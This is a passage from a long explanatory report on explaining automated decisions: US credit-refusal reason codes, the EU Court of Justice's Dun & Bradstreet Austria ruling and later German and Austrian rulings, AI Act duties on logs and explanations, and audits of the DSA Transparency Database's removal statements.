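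A large contribution to the score also doesn't mean that a factor is strong evidence of risk. Late payments and inquiries already reveal much of what credit use reveals about a person's finances. Among refused applicants in the simulation, revolving credit contributed 0.42 to the score gap on average, but learning about it after the rest of the file added only 0.19 to the evidence of default. The figures differ because they use different comparisons. A principal reason has to explain the score, so an applicant who reads it as the lender's view of what makes people default will often be misled.

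### Why "faithful" does not settle the choice

Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness, meaning how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did, isn't enough for a lender to choose between competing lists of reasons. They examined eight published tests of faithfulness and found that the tests check different claims. Three of them can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

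One test removes the named factors from the record and checks whether the score falls. Another keeps only the named factors and checks whether the score stays high. In the example where a short history and high credit use raise risk only in combination, a letter that names only the short history passes the first test, because removing that factor eliminates the 4 points. It fails the second, because the short history alone adds no risk. If either factor alone would trigger the full penalty, the same letter fails the first test, because high credit use still triggers the penalty when the short history is removed. It passes the second, because the short history alone keeps the score high.

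The letter is equally accurate about the model in these cases, but the meaning of "short credit history" differs. It can mean that the refusal depended on the short history or that the short history was enough for a refusal. The phrase is too short to show which meaning applies, so Shanklin and colleagues look to the purpose of the letter and the rules about it.

The researchers think the reference should be an approved applicant close to the pass mark, because the letter explains why a lender refused someone instead of approving them, and Congress wanted applicants to learn where they fell short. One of the two official methods already uses this kind of reference. The Wells Fargo method allows it, but the researchers' illustration used a much stronger profile, with each factor at a favourable 75th percentile. On the invented scorecard, their argument favours credit use as the leading reason.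 This seems right for an applicant who wants to know what separated them from the people who got loans, though the commentary still permits comparison with all applicants.

Factors are harder to rank when they interact. Splitting a joint effect equally between two factors avoids counting it twice, but can push the most useful correction off the list. Ranking each factor by the effect of changing it alone would leave out both problems when either is enough for the penalty, because fixing only one achieves nothing. Shanklin and colleagues do not settle how to handle these cases, and neither does any rule in the commentary.

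### What applicants can do with the reasons

Barocas and colleagues raise a more basic objection. They compare principal reasons with counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would have led to approval, such as earning $5,000 more. Both include only a few factors, and Barocas and colleagues argue that the usefulness of both depends on four assumptions that people rarely examine.

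Giving applicants a list of reasons for refusal assumes that each factor corresponds to something a person can do. An applicant who reads "income insufficient" may find a better-paid job, but the new job resets the length of employment, which the model may also count, so the applicant could end up no closer to a loan. Someone who waits for a raise instead improves on both factors. The letter may not have mentioned length of employment, because it wasn't a problem at the time.

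Another assumption is that a lender can compare unlike factors by looking at how they vary in its own data. In one lender's data, a year in a job might be equivalent to $5,000 of income, and in a competitor's it might be equivalent to $10,000. The two lenders could give the same person different reasons, and neither figure reflects how hard the changes would be for that person.

Lenders also have to assume that the rest of the applicant's life doesn't matter. Someone who needs a new job for its health insurance won't stay in the old one to improve a credit score. A lender could give better advice if it knew about the applicant's health, family and plans, but collecting this information would be a serious invasion of privacy.

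The remaining assumption is about the model. Lenders retrain models, so advice can go out of date before an applicant has managed to follow it. A model may also favour people with two to four years in a job over those with five or more, in which case an applicant given the reason "length of employment" can't tell whether a longer or shorter time would be better. Lenders set interest rates too, and the changes that would get someone a loan at a high rate may not be the ones that would get them a low rate.

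The invented scorecard shows how much a principal reason can differ from useful advice. Suppose the pass mark is 145, so the applicant needs 40 more points. Credit use is the leading reason when the applicant is compared with near-passing applicants, but even a perfect result on it would add only 35. A perfect payment history would add 45, enough to pass, but nobody can undo late payments quickly. The practical route is probably to pay down the cards and improve something else, but neither list of reasons includes that advice.

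Barocas and colleagues also object to the power this gives lenders. A lender decides which factors to disclose, how to scale them and which group to compare the applicant with, so it can choose the explanation that suits it, and the applicant can't see the alternatives. Letting applicants explore many possible changes would reduce this power, but enough exploration would reveal the model, which lenders want to keep secret.

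These are good reasons not to treat the letter as a plan for getting a loan, but they are much weaker reasons not to use it to find errors. An applicant who has never missed a payment but reads "delinquent past or present credit obligations with others" doesn't need to know how the model weighs its factors. The sample letter tells them they can get a free copy of their credit report within 60 days and dispute what is wrong. Most of the four assumptions don't matter here, because the applicant is correcting a record rather than changing their circumstances. The lender only has to name the factor that contains the error, which is why the choice of comparison group and the treatment of interactions matter so much.

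The case for deterrence is plausible but narrower. Shanklin and colleagues note that it works mainly against lenders who treat people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex, since those lenders would have to admit it or lie. An accurate letter doesn't show whether an innocent-sounding factor stands in for such a characteristic. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve warned in November that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending practices. "Length of employment" is on the CFPB's checklist. One applicant with one letter couldn't detect that kind of pattern, but a regulator with thousands of letters and data on the applicants might.

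### Ticking the nearest box

A checklist tempts lenders to use the reasons already printed on it. In September 2023, the CFPB stated in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* that lenders using AI or complex models may not rely on the sample checklist when its reasons don't fit. A lender breaks the law if it ticks the closest box and that box is inaccurate. It has to change the form, or tick "other" and write in the real reason, even if the reason will surprise the applicant.

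Under the circular, a reason can also be true but too vague. If a model refuses someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be good enough, even if the lender believes profession matters because of future income. If a lender cuts someone's credit limit because of where they shop, "purchasing history" would probably fail too, and the lender might have to name the type of shop or goods. This standard is demanding for a fixed code set, because a model with hundreds of unusual inputs would need hundreds of codes, or a catch-all code with a space that somebody fills in properly every time.

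The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, along with a 2022 circular on refusals by complex algorithms (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) counts 67 documents withdrawn that day and advises lawyers on how to keep using them in court. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* quotes the agency calling the withdrawal "not necessarily final".

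The withdrawal left the legal requirements unchanged, because the circular was a policy statement that imposed none of its own. Its central point came from the notes to the sample forms, which remain in place. Under those notes, a lender doesn't meet its duty "by simply checking the closest identifiable factor listed". In their example, a lender that considers only references from banks should give the reason as "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". But lenders and applicants have lost the CFPB's account of how this applies to shopping data, professions and other inputs that nobody had in mind when the checklist was written.

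The shop agent that records "no longer needed" by default is choosing the closest listed reason as a matter of policy. US regulation prohibits lenders from doing this, although their software would allow it.

### Regulation B in 2026 and Colorado's law

The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026. The amendment took effect on 21 July, according to *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B*, a summary by the law firm Winthrop. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* describes three main changes. The amendment removed the "effects test", under which a neutral policy could be unlawful because of its effect on a protected group. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying, and restricted special credit programmes that use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies.

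Shanklin and colleagues confirm that the rule left the notice requirements in place, so lenders must still give reasons. But the changes do affect what an applicant can do with those reasons. If many letters from one lender cite a factor that mostly excludes members of one group, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, in the CFPB's present view, doesn't make the lender liable for that effect alone. The letters may still be useful evidence of deliberate discrimination, which remains illegal.

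By contrast, Colorado's amended AI law will apply from January 2027 to important decisions about people in lending and several other fields when automated software plays a material part in them. In outline, a company that makes an unfavourable decision will have to explain it in plain language, describe the software's role, and give the person a chance to correct wrong data and ask for a human review. The federal notice doesn't describe the software's role, so an applicant who reads "excessive obligations in relation to income" can't tell whether a person, a scorecard or a language model reached that conclusion.

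*Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the state's Department of Law has adopted rules that expressly cover loan servicing and debt collection. This could matter more for AI agents than the rules on new loans. Scoring models already handle many applications, but a borrower who asks to postpone a payment or settle a debt may well deal with an agent that reads messages, looks up the account and chooses what to offer. If the agent refuses, the company may have to explain a decision that was not based on a score and that no sample checklist was written to cover.

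## What a European court says an explanation must contain: Dun &amp; Bradstreet Austria

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right to ask a company to explain a decision about them if it was made by automated means alone and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". On 27 February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on what this phrase requires. The case, C-203/22, was about a phone contract costing €10 a month.

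### A good score and a refusal

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025) began when a mobile phone operator refused to give a customer, CK, a new or extended contract because she wasn't creditworthy enough, according to an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which sells credit ratings. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that it had already told her enough and that the rest was a trade secret. It had given her a score and told her that certain social and demographic data had received "equal weighting".

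In October 2019 an Austrian court held that this explanation was inadequate. The ruling became final, but Dun & Bradstreet gave CK no further information. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, decided that the company had met its obligation. CK challenged that decision in Vienna's administrative court.

An expert consulted by the Vienna court said that CK needed the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value of each factor in her case, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check this, the company would also have to list the scores it had produced with the same calculation in the six months before and after hers.

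The court also noticed that the score CK had received showed very good credit standing. Someone with that score should have had no trouble getting a €10 contract, so Dun & Bradstreet might have explained a different calculation from the one that led to the refusal. The Vienna court referred the case to the Court of Justice.

### The procedure "actually applied"

The Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and must show her which of her personal data the company used. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), she must also be able to understand how the company used them. A company must provide such an explanation even if its system is complicated.

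The Court based this on the explanation's purpose. The GDPR generally lets people contest an automated decision, give their point of view and have a human intervene, and they can't do this effectively without knowing the reasons for the decision.

A complex formula or a detailed description of every step fails this test because it isn't concise or intelligible. The expert's list included the formula, so it was the wrong measure of what CK needed. The Court suggested that the Vienna court might accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result.

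For example, the applicant on the invented US scorecard would learn that a perfect payment history would have been enough to pass, but perfect credit use would not. This answer is definite and doesn't require the lender to choose a comparison group, though the lender still has to choose which changes to report.

The mismatch in CK's case led to a stricter requirement that the explanation cover the calculation actually used. If Dun & Bradstreet had produced a separate profile for the phone operator, CK could ask for it as part of her own personal data, and the company would have to explain why it differed from the "equal weighting" score.

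The Vienna court also asked whether CK must receive enough information to verify the explanation, but the Court's answer doesn't include that requirement. Another part of Article 15 lets her check that her data are correct, but she might need the formula or other people's scores to test the explanation itself.

### Who weighs a trade secret

A company that considers some of the information a trade secret, or finds other people's data in it, must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally excluded access when it would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR doesn't allow this, because the interests must be weighed case by case.

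This procedure could partly solve the verification problem, since a judge who has the formula can compare it with the explanation. But it is slow. The Court of Justice ruled more than five years after CK won her case against Dun & Bradstreet.

### What later courts have ordered

Two months later, a regional court in Bavaria turned the Court's suggestion into a specific format. In LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), a woman had applied to several banks for loans of about €2,500 to €3,000, and all had refused. The court ordered the credit agency to disclose the scores it had sent out and the data behind them. The agency also had to state, for each item of data, what the score would have been without it. If several similar items made no difference individually, the agency had to group them and give the score without the group.

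An invented example shows why the grouping matters:

| Item left out | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 88 |
| Late payment in March | 88 |
| Late payment in June | 88 |
| Both late payments | 95 |
| Recent change of address | 90 |

If the agency left out the fourth row, the reader would conclude that late payments had no effect. But the order covers only similar items, so a late payment and a high card balance that each trigger the same penalty could still both show no effect. For some data, it is also unclear what leaving an item out means. Removing a late payment gives a clean record, but removing a person's age leaves a blank, and the order doesn't specify how the agency should fill it.

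LG Bayreuth considered this format adequate because it helps people avoid behaviour that counts against them. The court reasoned that a formula would not help the applicant but would help anyone seeking the agency's trade secrets. It also awarded her €3,000 for the powerlessness she described, although it thought a lawful procedure might well have led to the same refusals.

The administrative court in Wiesbaden took a similar view in November 2025. According to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, SCHUFA, Germany's dominant credit agency, had given a loan applicant a score of 85.96%. The bank classed this as "significantly increased to high risk", though the applicant had no record of missed payments. SCHUFA now has to rank the factors by their influence on the score, explain why they help to predict repayment, and show how changes would affect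 the result. It can keep its formula and comparison groups secret. As in US refusal letters, different methods of ranking the factors can put different ones at the top.

SCHUFA had already announced a simpler score, and the Wiesbaden judges counted that against its claim to secrecy. The new score uses twelve factors instead of more than 250 possible ones, and the points for each add up to the total. The factors include the age of the oldest credit account and the number of recent credit enquiries, according to PwC Legal. Simplifying the calculation is probably better than explaining a complicated one, at least where the simpler score predicts nearly as well.

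Other rulings have been less favourable to applicants. In April 2025, a regional court in Munich held that a company doesn't have to explain its scoring logic if there was no automated decision in the GDPR's sense. The court also accepted that the algorithm was a trade secret (Gesetze Bayern (2025), Bavaria's database of rulings).

Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), limited the right in a similar way in June. A mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in 2019. A lower court thought he was entitled to an explanation because a bad score could lead the company to refuse payment by invoice or in instalments. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned that ruling because nobody had established that the company had made such a decision about him. This is hard on people who don't know whether a decision took place, since a shop's website may simply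 not offer them the option to pay by invoice.

Companies are also supposed to disclose automated decisions without being asked. In a decision published by the privacy organisation noyb (2025), the Austrian data protection authority found that a company had broken this duty and had then failed to give the information when the person requested it.

These rules may change, because the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025, including to its provisions on automated decisions. The Austrian data protection authority (Datenschutzbehörde) expected negotiations to take at least two to three years, according to its *DSB Newsletter Nr. 03/25* (2025).

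### Applying the ruling to an AI agent

The Court of Justice did not consider reason codes, execution traces or AI agents. Applying its standard to them goes beyond the ruling, and a court could disagree.

Suppose CK's phone operator uses an AI agent. The agent reads her application, requests a credit score, reads the operator's policy and refuses the contract with the code INSUFFICIENT_CREDIT. The code is concise and easy to understand, but it would probably fail the Court's test because it doesn't identify the data behind the refusal or what would have changed the outcome. The real operator had already given CK the same information when it told her that her credit was insufficient.

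The code may also be inaccurate. If the agent selected it after deciding, it might not describe the procedure "actually applied".

Giving her the raw trace would probably fail too, because it is close to the detailed description of every step that the Court rejected. The trace would also be incomplete, since it would contain the score the agent received but not the credit agency's calculation. Some of it might reveal fraud rules or other customers' data, in which case the operator would have to let an authority or court decide what CK could see. The trace would be far more useful to the authority or court than to CK, because they could use it to check the operator's explanation.

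A code linked to the facts of her case has a better chance. With invented figures, the notice could read:

> CREDIT_SCORE_BELOW_MINIMUM. Your credit score on 3 March was 61. This contract requires 65. An unpaid bill of €240 lowered your score. Without that bill, it would have been 72, and we would have offered you the contract.

CK now knows what to dispute. If she paid the bill, she can send the receipt. The operator can still count how often the code appears across thousands of refusals, and can store a link from each fact to the trace event that supports it.

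Neither company could write this notice alone. The operator knows the minimum score, but only the credit agency can calculate what the score would have been without the bill. To give explanations like this, an operator would need its supplier to send these recalculated scores along with every actual score.

The last sentence of the notice is the hardest to justify for an agent. If the operator reran a policy gate with a score of 72, it would give a definite answer, but a language model might not. If the operator removed the bill and reran the agent, it might accept CK in 14 of 20 runs, and the operator could truthfully tell her only that the bill made a refusal more likely. The Court's standard would be easier to meet if a gate made the decision and the agent only handled the conversation.

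A record of who or what decided would also help with the question in the Austrian mail-order case. If the log records that the agent refused the contract and that no employee reviewed the refusal, CK has good evidence that the decision was automated.

### The AI Act's duties on logs, oversight and explanation

The EU's AI Act adds separate duties for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists many of these by use, including hiring and credit scoring. A shop's refund agent probably isn't on the list. Annex I covers systems that are part of regulated products, such as medical devices.

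The duties fall on different companies. The provider develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer uses it.

| Article | Who must act | What they must do | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it automatically logs events | Deployers and regulators |
| 14 | Provider, with staff assigned by the deployer | Make it possible for people to understand, override and stop the system | People affected, indirectly |
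| 86 | Deployer | Explain the system's role and the main elements of a decision | The affected person, on request |

Only Article 86 gives the affected person a right to an explanation. Article 12 concerns tracing what a system did, so a log could presumably comply without containing any reasons. Article 14 matters for codes because a supervisor who sees only INSUFFICIENT_CREDIT has little basis for overriding a refusal.

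*Article 86* requires a "clear and meaningful" explanation only for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers, notes that the right also covers decisions in which a human took part, unlike the GDPR's rules on purely automated ones. A deployer would therefore still have to explain an agent's refusals even if an employee approved them. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right.

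*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed Articles 12 and 14 to 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for those in Annex I. Many sources still give August 2026 as the start of all these duties, as the Agent Audit Trail draft does for logging. Systems already in use before the new dates are generally exempt until someone significantly changes their design, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

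It is less clear whether Article 86 has taken effect in practice. It isn't among the postponed provisions in the amended timetable (Holistic AI's *Article 113*), so formally it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them don't apply until December 2027. A deployer could argue that there are no high-risk systems to explain until then. An applicant could reply that lawmakers chose not to postpone Article 86 when they amended the timetable.

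According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Commission published draft guidelines in May 2026 on which systems are high-risk, and has until August 2027 to issue the final version. The amending regulation mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of technologies that the bodies certifying AI systems use to describe their expertise. The Act's requirements for an agent depend mainly on what a company uses it for, so an agent that decides on loans has to meet requirements that one issuing refunds for lamps does not.

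## Standard reasons for removing online content: the EU's public database

Under the GDPR, a company explains a decision to one person at a time. The Digital Services Act (DSA), another EU law, also requires online platforms to publish their reasons for removing content. These reasons follow a standard form so that outsiders can count and compare them.

Article 17 of the DSA requires hosting services, which store material for their users, to send a statement of reasons to anyone whose content they remove or restrict. The statement covers what the service did, the facts it relied on, any use of automation, which law or contract term the content broke and why, and how to challenge the decision. Article 24(5) requires online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, to also send their statements to the DSA Transparency Database, which the European Commission runs and anyone can search.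 The largest platforms began submitting statements in September 2023, and the duty extended to other platforms in February 2024.

The public copy contains less than the one the user gets. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it leaves out personal data, the options for redress and the content itself, so readers can see the reason for removing a post without seeing the post.

### One removal, field by field

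The European Commission's *Statement of reason details* (2026) shows that TikTok reported the removal below on 18 May 2026. The last column follows *API and Schema*, the Commission's description of the database's fields.

| Field | TikTok's entry | How platforms fill it in |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction | Removal of content | Fixed list |
| Facts relied on | A report alleged a breach of TikTok's Community Guidelines. | Free text |
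| Ground | Content incompatible with terms and conditions | Two options: illegal or incompatible |
| Contractual reference | Harassment and Bullying | Free text |
| Explanation | A general paragraph on harassment, with a note that someone had reported the content | Free text |
| Category | Illegal or harmful speech | Fixed list of 16 |
| Information source | Own voluntary initiative | Fixed list of four |
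| Automated detection | No | Yes or no |
| Automated decision | Not automated | Not, partially or fully automated |

The statement shows that someone at TikTok removed a text in 29 countries, two days after a user posted it. The reason is much less clear, because the explanation lists harassment, humiliation, threats, doxxing (publishing someone's private details) and retaliation without specifying which of these the user did. Ten minutes earlier, TikTok had sent the European Commission a statement about a different removal with the same paragraph on harassment, so the free-text field is working as another, longer standard label.

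The facts field mentions a report, which conflicts with the source field's value, "own voluntary initiative". The list also offers "other type of notification", but TikTok may count only formal notices of illegal content as notifications. A researcher who used the source field to measure how often platforms act on users' complaints would miss this case.

The category can mislead too. TikTok cited only its own terms and entered "N/A" for whether the text was illegal, so its choice of "Illegal or harmful speech" doesn't mean it considered the text illegal. Another TikTok entry in the European Commission's database is for a video that software detected and removed under a rule against misinformation. Its category is "Negative effects on civic discourse or elections", but the rule also covers hoaxes about public safety. If TikTok always uses this category for that rule, a count of election-related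 removals based on the category would include false rumours about a flood.

### Billions of statements, mostly about shopping

The database's front page, which the European Commission updates, shows 3.80 billion statements in 180 days, or about 21 million a day. They come from 367 platforms, which reported that 43% of the decisions were fully automated. The total varies. In July 2026, the Commission's search page showed 3.07 billion for the previous six months.

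Most entries in the database aren't about speech. Kieran Maynard, whose website *EU DSA* regroups the official data, warns that a few marketplaces dominate the totals and that Google Shopping alone removes hundreds of millions of product listings a month. In *The DSA Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023) audited the first 100 days and found that Google Shopping had filed more than a billion of the 1.49 billion statements.

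The 43% figure is a poor guide to any one platform. In the second half of 2025, TikTok reported 91% of its decisions as fully automated, while Facebook and Instagram reported none (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026, *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*). The value "fully automated" also doesn't show what kind of software made the decision. It could be a word filter, a statistical model or an AI agent, and each would leave very different evidence about the reason.

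Non-technical readers can explore the totals on a public dashboard. The European Commission's *Explore Data Overview* rates the dashboard as needing little technical knowledge and the research tools as needing a lot. According to the FAQ, the dashboard has no filters for country or language, so a reader who wants to know how platforms treat posts in Estonian has to download the data files.

### The new list of July 2025

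Platforms also publish transparency reports, which give totals for their moderation over several months. Until 2025 each platform largely chose its own format. The Commission then introduced compulsory templates that software can read, and the first reports to use them cover July to December 2025. The Commission changed the database's categories on 1 July 2025 to match the templates.

| Before July 2025 | Since July 2025 |
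|---|---|
| Scope of platform service | Other violation of provider's terms and conditions |
| Unsafe and/or illegal products | Unsafe, non-compliant or prohibited products |
| Pornography or sexualized content | No category of its own |
| Non-consensual behaviour | No category of its own |
| No equivalent | Consumer information infringements |
| No equivalent | Cyber violence |
| No equivalent | Cyber violence against women |
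| No equivalent | Type of alleged illegal content not specified by the notifier |

The loss of the pornography category matters because Pinterest and X had each used it more than any other in the first 100 days. "Adult sexual material" and "nudity" are now optional keywords under "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions", the main catch-all code. If a platform removes a pornographic image and leaves the keyword blank, nobody can distinguish the removal from one for, say, posting in the wrong language.

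The change also makes the statistics hard to compare over time. Older statements keep their old labels, so recorded pornography removals would fall to zero in July 2025 even if platforms had removed as much as before. Removals recorded under the catch-all category could rise in the same month for the same reason.

### Why the catch-all is so popular

"Other violation of provider's terms and conditions" is the most common category on the database's front page. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) attributes this partly to the list of categories itself. Threatening someone breaks a platform's rule against threats and also its terms, because the rule is part of the terms. Both the specific category and the catch-all therefore apply, and the Commission gives no rule for choosing between them. The lamp refund had the same problem, since two facts applied and there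 was only one label.

Ranucci and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 assign the categories to passages from 447 policy documents of 31 large services. The catch-all made up 21.4% of the model's labels and often appeared alongside a specific category. This is weak evidence, because a human reader agreed with only 12% of the model's catch-all labels in a sample of 75 passages. The overlap in the official list is better evidence because anyone can check it.

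Platforms make the database less informative by skipping optional fields. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci examined all 353.12 million statements that eight social networks submitted between 25 September 2023 and 2 January 2024. No network recorded the language of the content. Only Pinterest and X added a second category, in less than 0.04% of their statements. YouTube attached a keyword to about 83% of its statements, but the keyword was always "other" because, it said, it had not finished matching its own rules to the Commission's list.

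The legal ground is just as uniform. Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Transparency*, sampled 131 million statements from the largest platforms, including shops and app stores, and, according to Ranucci and colleagues, estimated that over 99.8% of statements cite the platform's own terms instead of a law. Platforms have good reason to do this, because their terms are the same everywhere while national laws differ. But it makes the database nearly useless for counting illegal content, which was one of its purposes. LinkedIn and Pinterest say they report content under their terms even when it also breaks the law. Platforms can mark such cases in an optional field, but in the second half of 2025 only Snapchat did so systematically, for 28.9% of the relevant actions.

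### How much the free text explains

The free-text fields could make up for broad categories. Brandes (2026) tested this in *Record Sufficiency* by taking one statement from each of 25 platforms, having a language model grade them and checking the grades. In 18 statements, no free text explained why the item broke the rule. Most of these restated the rule or described the process. The best statement named two permissions that a browser extension requested but didn't use, so the developer would know exactly what to fix.

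One platform had entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for the facts. Another said that it didn't know when the user had posted the content, and had entered the date of the decision instead so that it could upload the statement. Twenty-three of the 25 statements came from a single day, so the sample can't show how common these problems are. It does show that the database's automatic checks, which reject a statement if the facts field is missing, can still accept one that gives no facts.

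### Comparing platforms

*Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2023) studied the first 60 days of the database. According to Ranucci and colleagues' summary, TikTok reported nearly 350 times as many moderation actions per user as X. X has only ever submitted statements about illegal content, while TikTok also submits removals under its own rules, so much of the gap comes from what each company reports rather than how strictly it moderates.

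TikTok also supplied more than 60% of the data in that study. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci point out that an analysis of automation across all platforms together would mostly describe TikTok. A regulator who pooled reason codes from several firms' AI agents would face the same problem if one firm used its agent much more than the others did.

Some differences come from gaps in the list. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (Tessa, Amram and colleagues, 2025) notes that the list has no content type for accounts, so a platform that suspends one has to choose "other" and explain in free text. The 2025 changes did not add one. In the second half of that year, more than 75% of Facebook's and Instagram's statements had the content type "other", and all of those were about accounts. Pinterest used "other" for everything, usually with the explanation "Pin", its own word for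 a post.

### Conflicts with the platforms' own reports

The new templates let researchers compare the database with the transparency reports by computer. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci did this for 630.27 million statements from the same eight social networks. The table gives the number of actions, in millions, that each platform took on its own initiative under its terms between July and December 2025, and the two columns should match.

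| Platform | Database | Transparency report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 |
| Instagram | 53.09 | 55.92 |
| Pinterest | 168.57 | 184.34 |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 |
| YouTube (without ads) | 0.17 | 29.95 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 |
| X | None | 20.87 |

YouTube's figures differ by a factor of about 176. The error isn't always in the same direction. The database lists 1,755,538 Snapchat actions that followed a formal notice of illegal content, while Snapchat's report lists 2,961. Snapchat may be classifying the same actions differently in the two places, but the data isn't enough to confirm this.

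Figures on automation also conflict. In its 2023 transparency report, Facebook said it had automatically removed 46.68 million pieces of content over about five months, or 94% of the total. None of its statements in the database were marked "fully automated". Facebook may have chosen "partially" because its staff check the software's accuracy from time to time, though nobody reviews individual posts before they are removed. Two companies with identical systems could therefore report different values in good faith. TikTok's figures differed in the opposite direction, with 95% of decisions automated in the database and 45% of removals automated in its report.

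X is the extreme case. Over the first 100 days, it marked every decision as made without automation, although it said in its own report that automated tools took 74% of some two million actions on accounts. It also reported acting on every item the day a user posted it, and that 99.8% of the items were synthetic media, such as AI-generated images. Two years later, nearly all of its 218,000 statements were still labeled synthetic media.

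### What the standard fields revealed

Each statement looks plausible alone, since a person could well remove an AI-generated image on the day it appears. The pattern looks implausible only when a researcher can count the same three fields across hundreds of thousands of statements and compare the results with seven other platforms. Nobody outside X could have done this if the explanations had existed only as letters to users.

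The dates were just as useful. On 5 October 2023, YouTube reported 732,400 actions, more than six times its daily median. Almost all were ads it said it had disabled without automation, which Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci consider implausible. LinkedIn's numbers fell every weekend, which fits its claim that people make most of its decisions (though its users are also less active then). Snapchat reported hundreds of notices from "trusted flaggers", organisations that national authorities appoint to report illegal content, before any had been appointed. Snapchat had its own programme with the same name. The mistake was obvious because the database used a fixed value with a legal definition, but it might have gone unnoticed in free text.

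The law requires X and TikTok to report decisions "without undue delay", but in the second half of 2025 X typically took 31 days and TikTok nearly 18.

### What nobody could check from outside

These findings describe how platforms report removals. They don't show whether a platform was right to remove anything, because the database doesn't include the removed content. If one platform's removals are mostly "scams and/or fraud" and another's are mostly "violence", the platforms may have different users or may label similar posts differently. Researchers also can't calculate what share of posts a platform removes, because the database doesn't include the total number of posts.

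When the database and a platform's transparency report conflict, comparing them doesn't show which is wrong. The comparison also misses any action the platform omitted from both. Tessa, Amram and colleagues therefore propose checking both against the platform's internal data, which requires access to the moderation system's records. Article 40 of the DSA gives approved researchers a route to platform data, but Ranucci and colleagues describe that access as unreliable so far.

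In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy argues that counts of removals and appeals can't show whether moderation is accurate. To judge accuracy, an auditor needs figures such as precision (the share of flagged content that breaks the rules) and recall (the share of rule-breaking content that the software catches). The new templates include these figures for the largest platforms. YouTube reported a recall of 0.9996 for ads and 0.0015 for users' posts. It seems more likely that YouTube calculated the two figures in different ways than that its software misses 99.85% of the posts that break its rules. If it did, an outsider can't learn much from either figure.

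The 2024 European Parliament elections were an early test of whether the codes could show changes in how platforms moderated content. Shahi, Tessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database*, analysed 1.58 billion actions to look for a change around the elections. They concluded that the database's design might have hidden one even if the platforms had reported every action fully.

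### Public scrutiny or form-filling

Before the database existed, transparency reports gave totals for six months or more, and outsiders could learn very little about individual decisions. Kaushal and colleagues call the database "revolutionary" by comparison, but conclude that its reliance on self-reported data limits what it can show. *Trading nuance for scale?* (2025) argues that the database helps outsiders scrutinize platforms despite its flaws.

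Critics, including Brandes, reply that platforms can comply by filling in the required fields without explaining anything. *Big data, small answers* (Groesch, Birrer and colleagues, 2025) judges the database against its three legal aims (transparency, scrutiny of decisions and monitoring of illegal content) and finds that it falls short. Ranucci and colleagues report that the paper found nearly half of the platforms it studied gave no meaningful information beyond the compulsory category.

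The audits support the critics' view that the database has revealed little about content moderation. Its best results have been about bad data. These still have some value, because a company's report on itself is easier to distrust when the company's own statements contradict it. The contradictions are public only because the law required the company to answer the same question twice.

Both of Trujillo's teams want more of the optional fields to become compulsory, but YouTube's use of "other" for every keyword suggests that some platforms would fill them with uninformative answers. Ranucci and colleagues also want different lists for different kinds of service, because an encyclopedia and a marketplace need mostly different categories. That would probably make the codes more informative but allow fewer comparisons between services.

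### Whether regulators have used the data

The clearest official response has been the Commission's new 2025 templates, which Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci describe as an answer to the problems that earlier studies had found in transparency reporting.

It is harder to link the data to action against a particular company. The Commission opened proceedings against X during the first 100 days of the database, partly over content moderation. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci see this as support for their doubts about X's statements, but the timing alone doesn't show that the Commission relied on those statements. In October 2025, the Commission reached preliminary findings against Meta. According to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks regulation, the findings concerned researchers' access to data, the tools for reporting illegal content, and appeals. Statements in the database don't describe how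 those tools work, so the Commission probably drew on other evidence.

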